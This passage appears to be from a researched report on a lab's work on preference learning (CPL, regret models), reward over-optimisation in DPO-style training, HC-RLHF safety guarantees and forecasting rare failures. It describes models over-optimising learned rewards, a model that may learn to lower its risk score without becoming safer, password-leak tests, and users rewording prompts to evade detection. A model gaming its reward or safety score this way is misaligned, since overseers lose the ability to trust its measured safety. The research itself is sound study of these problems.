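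They also applied the idea to chatbots. When companies train a chatbot on people's choices between single replies, they usually treat each reply as a separate task and ignore its effect on the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the program has learned rewards, because rewards are supposed to add up over a conversation. If it has learned advantages, the approach makes sense, because the reply with the highest advantage is already the best one. The paper's experiments can't confirm this interpretation for people who rate chatbots, because all the preferences came from a simulated judge that followed the regret model.

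### Training a policy directly

If the numbers are advantages, the program may not need a reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, CPL, that learns a policy directly from people's choices.

They used a common variant of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. In this variant, the advantage of an action equals the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives to it, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that sets the size of the bonus. Hejna and colleagues could therefore replace the advantages in the regret model with the policy's own probabilities. For a clip $\sigma$, let

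$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later steps count for less. If a person preferred clip $\sigma^+$ to clip $\sigma^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)} + e^{S(\sigma^-)}}.$$

Training reduces this loss by making the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other. Suppose each clip has three actions, and the policy gives each action a probability of 0.5 in the preferred clip and 0.25 in the other. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both set to 1, the preferred clip is $2^3 = 8$ times as likely under the policy, so the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 8/9. Shifting the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2 raises this to 27/28.

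Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and picking objects out of a bin, using data from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main method they compared it with first learned a reward function and then trained a policy on it. They describe this method as equivalent to T-REX when the data are pairs. With one comparison for every two clips, CPL beat earlier methods in five of the six tasks when the program received positions as numbers. When it received camera images, CPL and the reward-learning method were about equal, and CPL did better only with many more comparisons per clip. CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the reward-learning method, and had less than a quarter as many adjustable parameters.

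The preferences in these tests came from a program that calculated regret, so the tests show how well CPL works when its assumption is true. Results were mixed on four data sets with 100 or 500 human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots. CPL scored 109 on one hopping data set, where the next best method scored 89, but only 48 on one walking data set, where the best method scored 77. Hejna and colleagues suggested that the preferences in that walking data set might not follow the regret model, because one person had supplied them using rules planned in advance.

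CPL can also fail to rule out policies that mostly take actions nobody has judged, which matters for safety. Suppose a robot has three possible actions and people have only ever compared the first two, choosing each equally often. A policy that takes each of those two half the time fits the data perfectly, but so does one that takes each of them 10% of the time and the third 80% of the time. Hejna and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stick to actions in the data. They also noted that the method needs to know how heavily people discount the future and that long clips take a lot of computer memory.

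### Teaching people to fit the model

The adjustable-weights result suggests that people fit neither model exactly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers instead of the model. They used the delivery game again and compared each group they tried to influence with a control group they did not.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards the return model | Shift towards the regret model |
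|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's return or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Trained people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Significant but small | Slight, not significant |

Displaying the figures is only a proof of concept, since they aren't available when the true reward function is unknown. The reworded questions are easier to use. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

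When the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly, rewording the question had less predictable effects. One version meant to make people judge where the van ended up instead moved them significantly towards judging the quality of the decision.

Apart from the first experiment, the groups were very small. The statistical tests treated each choice as a separate observation, although one person made 50 of them, so the results probably look more certain than they are. In the experiment that trained people in the same game, the researchers dropped 9 of 19 people from the control group for inattention or poor understanding, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. The two groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

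The new-game result is less damaging to regret than it looks. Untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model better than return-trained people's choices fitted the return model, so training had less room to improve the fit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspected fatigue, since people who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating.

Whether such training improves the data or distorts people's preferences depends on how the answers will be used. The researchers tried to change only how people turned their values into choices, not the values themselves. Because they had taught everyone the true rewards, they could check whether a program learned better rewards from the altered answers, and it usually did. But making answers fit a model better did not always improve the data. After people trained in the same game to compare returns, their answers fitted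 the return model better, yet the program learned worse rewards from them. The researchers attributed this to the return model's difficulty in identifying the goal.

Outside the laboratory, researchers have no known rewards to check against. Rewording a question seems fairly safe, because it makes clear what people are supposed to judge. Training people to calculate regret is riskier, because they need some idea of the best possible behaviour. If the trainers supply that idea, the program may learn the trainers' goals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that asking about both outcomes and decisions may be useful. For example, answers about outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while answers about decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

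### What people expect of the agent

The regret formula also assumes that people judge a clip as if the agent will act perfectly from then on, but someone watching a clumsy robot may not. A short route along the edge of a staircase is best for a robot that never stumbles, but a longer route is better if the robot does stumble. Two people with the same goals could disagree about the routes because only one of them expects the robot to stumble.

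*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) proposed a preference model that includes people's beliefs about the agent's abilities. The theory gives an upper limit on how bad the final policy can be, based on how far those beliefs differ from an ideal set. In a study with human participants, these beliefs significantly affected preferences, and simple interventions could change them. In simulations, people's assuming a perfect agent was often a mistake.

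Researchers could also influence answers by telling people accurately what a robot can do. This seems easier to defend than teaching people a formula, because it corrects a factual mistake without changing their goals. But developers would need to know how capable the agent will be after training, and they may not know this when they collect the answers.

### Who did the work

Much of this research was joint work, and Niekum's lab did not lead most of it. W. Bradley Knox, then at the University of Texas at Austin, Bosch and Google Research, and Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, also at Texas, contributed equally to the 2022 paper. Their co-authors were Niekum, Serena Booth of MIT, Peter Stone of Texas and Sony AI, and Alessandro Allievi of Texas and Bosch. Sigurdur Orn Adalgeirsson of Google Research and Anca Dragan of Berkeley, whose InterACT lab was another BERI collaborator, were new co-authors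 on the advantage paper.

Joey Hejna of Stanford led the work on CPL. Rafael Rafailov, also of Stanford, proposed the link between advantages and probabilities, and Harshit Sikchi of Texas worked on the theory and experiments. Niekum was one of four senior researchers who advised them. Hatgis-Kessell had moved to Stanford by the time of the study on influencing people, which was done partly in Niekum's Amherst lab and partly by two groups at Texas. Dandekar's paper came from UMass Amherst.

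In their study on influencing people, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name the NSF, the Center for AI Safety and the Long-Term Future Fund as the lab's supporters. The last two fund work on risks from advanced AI, and the Center for AI Safety also supported CPL. BERI does not appear in the acknowledgements of that study, the CPL paper or the two papers Knox led.

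## Safety guarantees for language models: 2024 to 2026

On his UMass Amherst profile, Niekum asks how robots can learn from noisy interactions and still provide "strong probabilistic guarantees of correctness and safety". From 2024, his lab asked much the same question about language models, the programs behind chatbots. Like the robots, these models learn from people's choices and can score well on a learned measure while doing badly at what people want.

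### When more training makes a model worse

Optimising a language model too far against an imperfect reward can lower its real quality, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this problem in ordinary RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second to imitate it, then tracked the first model's score as they optimised a language model against the second.

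Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which, like CPL, trains a model directly on people's choices. It treats

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

as the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and puts that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose training doubles the probability of the reply a person preferred and halves that of the other. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives only 0.53, so the model has to move much further from its starting point to explain the same choice.

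Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, showed that these algorithms over-optimise too. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, at seven settings of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat human ones. As the models moved away from their starting point, quality rose and then fell. With the loosest settings of $\beta$, quality peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, hardly deteriorated.

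A formula from the earlier work on RLHF fitted these results well. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved, then quality follows

$$R(d) = d(a - b\log d),$$

with $a$ and $b$ estimated from the data. If $a$ is twice $b$, quality peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ and is back to its starting level at $d \approx 7.4$. A simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the formula.

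Rafailov and colleagues traced the problem to the gap that Hejna and colleagues had found in CPL, where training can shift probability towards replies that nobody has judged. All three algorithms did this in a toy problem with a single comparison. Discouraging long replies, which DPO is known to produce, did not fix the problem. Developers also can't rely on how well a model predicts people's choices, because this was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

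A year later, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) returned to that last difficulty in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They collected judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. If someone prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, the method trains the model to put a wider gap between A and B than between C and D. They tested two ways of choosing which preferences to compare, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

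| Training method | Choices predicted correctly | Replies that beat ordinary DPO's |
|---|---|---|
| DPO given the true size of each gap | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Strength comparisons, every preference equally represented | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Strength comparisons between random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The model that best predicted preferences did not write the best replies. Chittepu and colleagues suspected that it had learned many weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones. All the preferences came from AI systems' scores, and a reward model evaluated the replies, so it is still unclear how well people can make such comparisons.

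### Training under a cautious limit

A chatbot that refuses every request does no harm but is useless. If a single reward covers both helpfulness and harm, it is hard to tell how much of one the model has traded for the other. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which scores the two separately and trains the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit. It does not guarantee that the trained model meets the limit.

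*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) introduced HC-RLHF, a method that uses the Seldonian approach to provide a safety guarantee. Niekum and Philip Thomas jointly supervised the work. Austin Hoag, the engineer BERI had employed to build Seldonian software in Thomas's lab, was also a co-author, and had moved to Sony AI by the time of the paper.

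The method starts with pairs of replies to the same prompt, labelled separately for which is more helpful and which is more harmful. The program learns a reward from the helpfulness labels and a *cost*, which is higher for more harmful replies, from the harmfulness labels. Both use the Bradley-Terry formula.

The program then splits its prompts into a training set and a test set, and puts the test set aside. On the training set, it looks for the model with the highest reward that stays fairly close to the starting model and satisfies

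$$\text{average cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit, normally 0. Whenever the model breaks the limit, the program raises the penalty for cost.

The extra term makes the training deliberately pessimistic. A program that checks thousands of slightly different models against the same data will eventually find one that looks safe there partly by luck. Chittepu and colleagues therefore set

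$$K = 4\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $B$ is the number of replies in each training batch, $m$ is the number of test prompts, and $t$ is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for 90% confidence. With batches of 100 and a test set of 4,000, $K$ is about 0.56. If the costs have a standard deviation of 1, the model has to train to an average of −0.56, although −0.02 would be enough to pass the final test.

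### The pass-or-fail test

The finished model answers the prompts in the test set, and the cost model scores its answers. The program then calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the measured average and $s$ the standard deviation. The model passes if $U$ is no higher than 0.

Suppose the measured average is −0.10, the standard deviation is 1 and the developer wants 95% confidence, for which $t$ is about 1.65. With 1,000 prompts, the bound is $-0.10 + 1.65/\sqrt{1000} \approx -0.05$, so the model passes. With 200 prompts, the bound is $-0.10 + 1.65/\sqrt{200} \approx +0.02$, and the same model fails because there is too little evidence that it is safe. The program then returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

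Chittepu and colleagues proved that the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most $\delta$, which the user chooses. With $\delta = 0.1$, an unsafe model has at most a 10% chance of passing the test. That 10% is not the share of replies that are harmful, or the share of passing models that are unsafe. If every model a developer trained were unsafe, up to one in ten could still pass, and all of those would be unsafe. Retrying after a failure weakens the guarantee. If a developer tested ten unsafe models, each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 65%.

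The proof also assumes that the measured average follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation for large samples unless a few extreme costs dominate. Chittepu and colleagues offer an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, that avoids this assumption but requires costs to stay within a known range. The resulting test can be much harder to pass. With 4,000 prompts, 90% confidence and costs between −10 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.34 to the measured average, while the t-test adds 0.02 if the standard deviation is 1.

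### How the method performed

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, with $\delta = 0.1$ and 4,000 prompts for the safety test. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF and with the models before either kind of training.

An OpenAI model judged replies to 100 new prompts. For Llama, it found HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. It found HC-RLHF less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29, a difference that could be due to chance. The Qwen2.5 results were similar. HC-RLHF had a larger advantage in helpfulness when scored by the learned reward, which put it ahead in 92% of the cases where both Qwen2.5 models gave safe replies. But both models were trained on that reward, and the 2024 study is a good reason to discount such scores.

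To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the method 30 times on the smallest model with resampled sets of 1,000 training examples. Every model passed the test, and none broke the limit on a large separate data set. Thirty successes in a row would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent, but these runs reused the same data. No unsafe model reached the test, so the experiment didn't measure how well the test catches unsafe models.

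A harder experiment lowered the limit in steps from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF met the limit down to −7 but missed it at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met it at every step, as expected from its more cautious training. Each setting was run only once.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof takes the cost model as given, so the guarantee applies to the learned cost rather than to harm itself. If the cost model gives a low score to dangerous medical advice in a polite tone, more test prompts will only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Bayesian REX had the same weakness when its features missed something important. The OpenAI judge's ratings are a useful outside check on the cost model but are not part of the guarantee.

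The limit of 0 is also somewhat arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues left out the training terms that Safe RLHF uses to push the costs of harmful replies above 0 and those of harmless replies below it. Without these terms, adding 5 to every cost would fit the labels equally well, but a model with an average cost of −3 would then fail. A developer would need to calibrate the scale against replies that people have judged harmful or harmless before a limit of 0 meant much.

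The guarantee also holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as the test set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common after release and that people may reword them to evade detection, but they leave this problem to future work. The gap is serious because someone trying to misuse a chatbot will look for prompts that the test missed.

Finally, the average cost can be below 0 even when some replies are very harmful. If 9,999 replies each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 1,000, the average is −0.9. In a real example from *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a paper from outside the lab, safety training lowered a Qwen model's average harm score from 0.43 to 0.35, but its score for the most harmful replies rose from 0.71 to 0.74.

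### Later versions of the limit

Chittepu has since led two extensions. One, RAD, replaces the limit on average cost with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. The other, LARA, applies a safety limit without retraining the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA and briefly describes RAD.

LARA scores each possible reply as $r - \lambda c$, its reward minus a multiple of its cost. Suppose one reply has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 4 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the scores are 4.6 and 4.2, so the more helpful reply scores higher. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they are 4 and 4.5, so the safer one does. Raising $\lambda$ never raises the average cost, so the program can use a small set of prompts to quickly find the value that just meets the cost limit.

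LARA worked best when the model wrote several complete replies and the program picked the one with the highest score. The results came close to those of methods that retrain the model. But LARA returns to a limit on the average, and it has no pass-or-fail test at the end. Chittepu and colleagues describe its word-by-word steering as a heuristic that does not exactly enforce the limit. LARA applies a safety limit with less computation than HC-RLHF but provides weaker assurance.

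### Forecasting the worst failures

A model may pass a million test prompts and then receive ten billion from users. If one prompt in a hundred million makes it comply with a dangerous request, the test will probably miss the problem, and the failure will occur about a hundred times in use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried to make such failures easier to forecast.

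Schwarzer and Niekum started from a method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025. It scores each test prompt by how close the model came to failing, then extends the trend in the highest scores. If one prompt in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 scores above 3, the trend predicts that one in a million will score above 6. The method fails if users send a rare, more dangerous kind of prompt that the test didn't include. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tried.

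Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy was to change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. In *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025) had already trained agents to be easy to evaluate as well as good at their task. This fits Niekum's view, in his Future of Life Institute profile, that designers should build in support for auditing.

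A model can also become more predictable by becoming consistently dangerous. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, an early version of the training cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum then blocked the parts of each update that raised a prompt's risk. With this safeguard, training reduced the worst risk about as much as ordinary safety training did, and it cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training.

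In a simulated maze with rare traps, the new training cut the error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training cut it by a factor of 15. The new training helped more only after a further statistical correction to both. Most of the prompts and mazes were artificial, and the largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading systems have. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. They checked for this by sampling longer replies. One model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies before training and in none afterwards. The method addresses failures too rare to show up in an average, but its forecast lacks the stated limit on the chance of error that HC-RLHF provides.

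### Who funded the work

In the 2024 study, the lab credits the NSF, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Center for AI Safety. In the HC-RLHF paper, it credits the NSF, the Center for AI Safety and the Long-Term Future Fund. It credits the NSF and Open Philanthropy, which also funds BERI, in the papers on preference strength and forecasting and in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025). *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) acknowledges the NSF, Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and a gift from Amazon, where Niekum holds a concurrent appointment. The acknowledgements in these six papers do not mention BERI.
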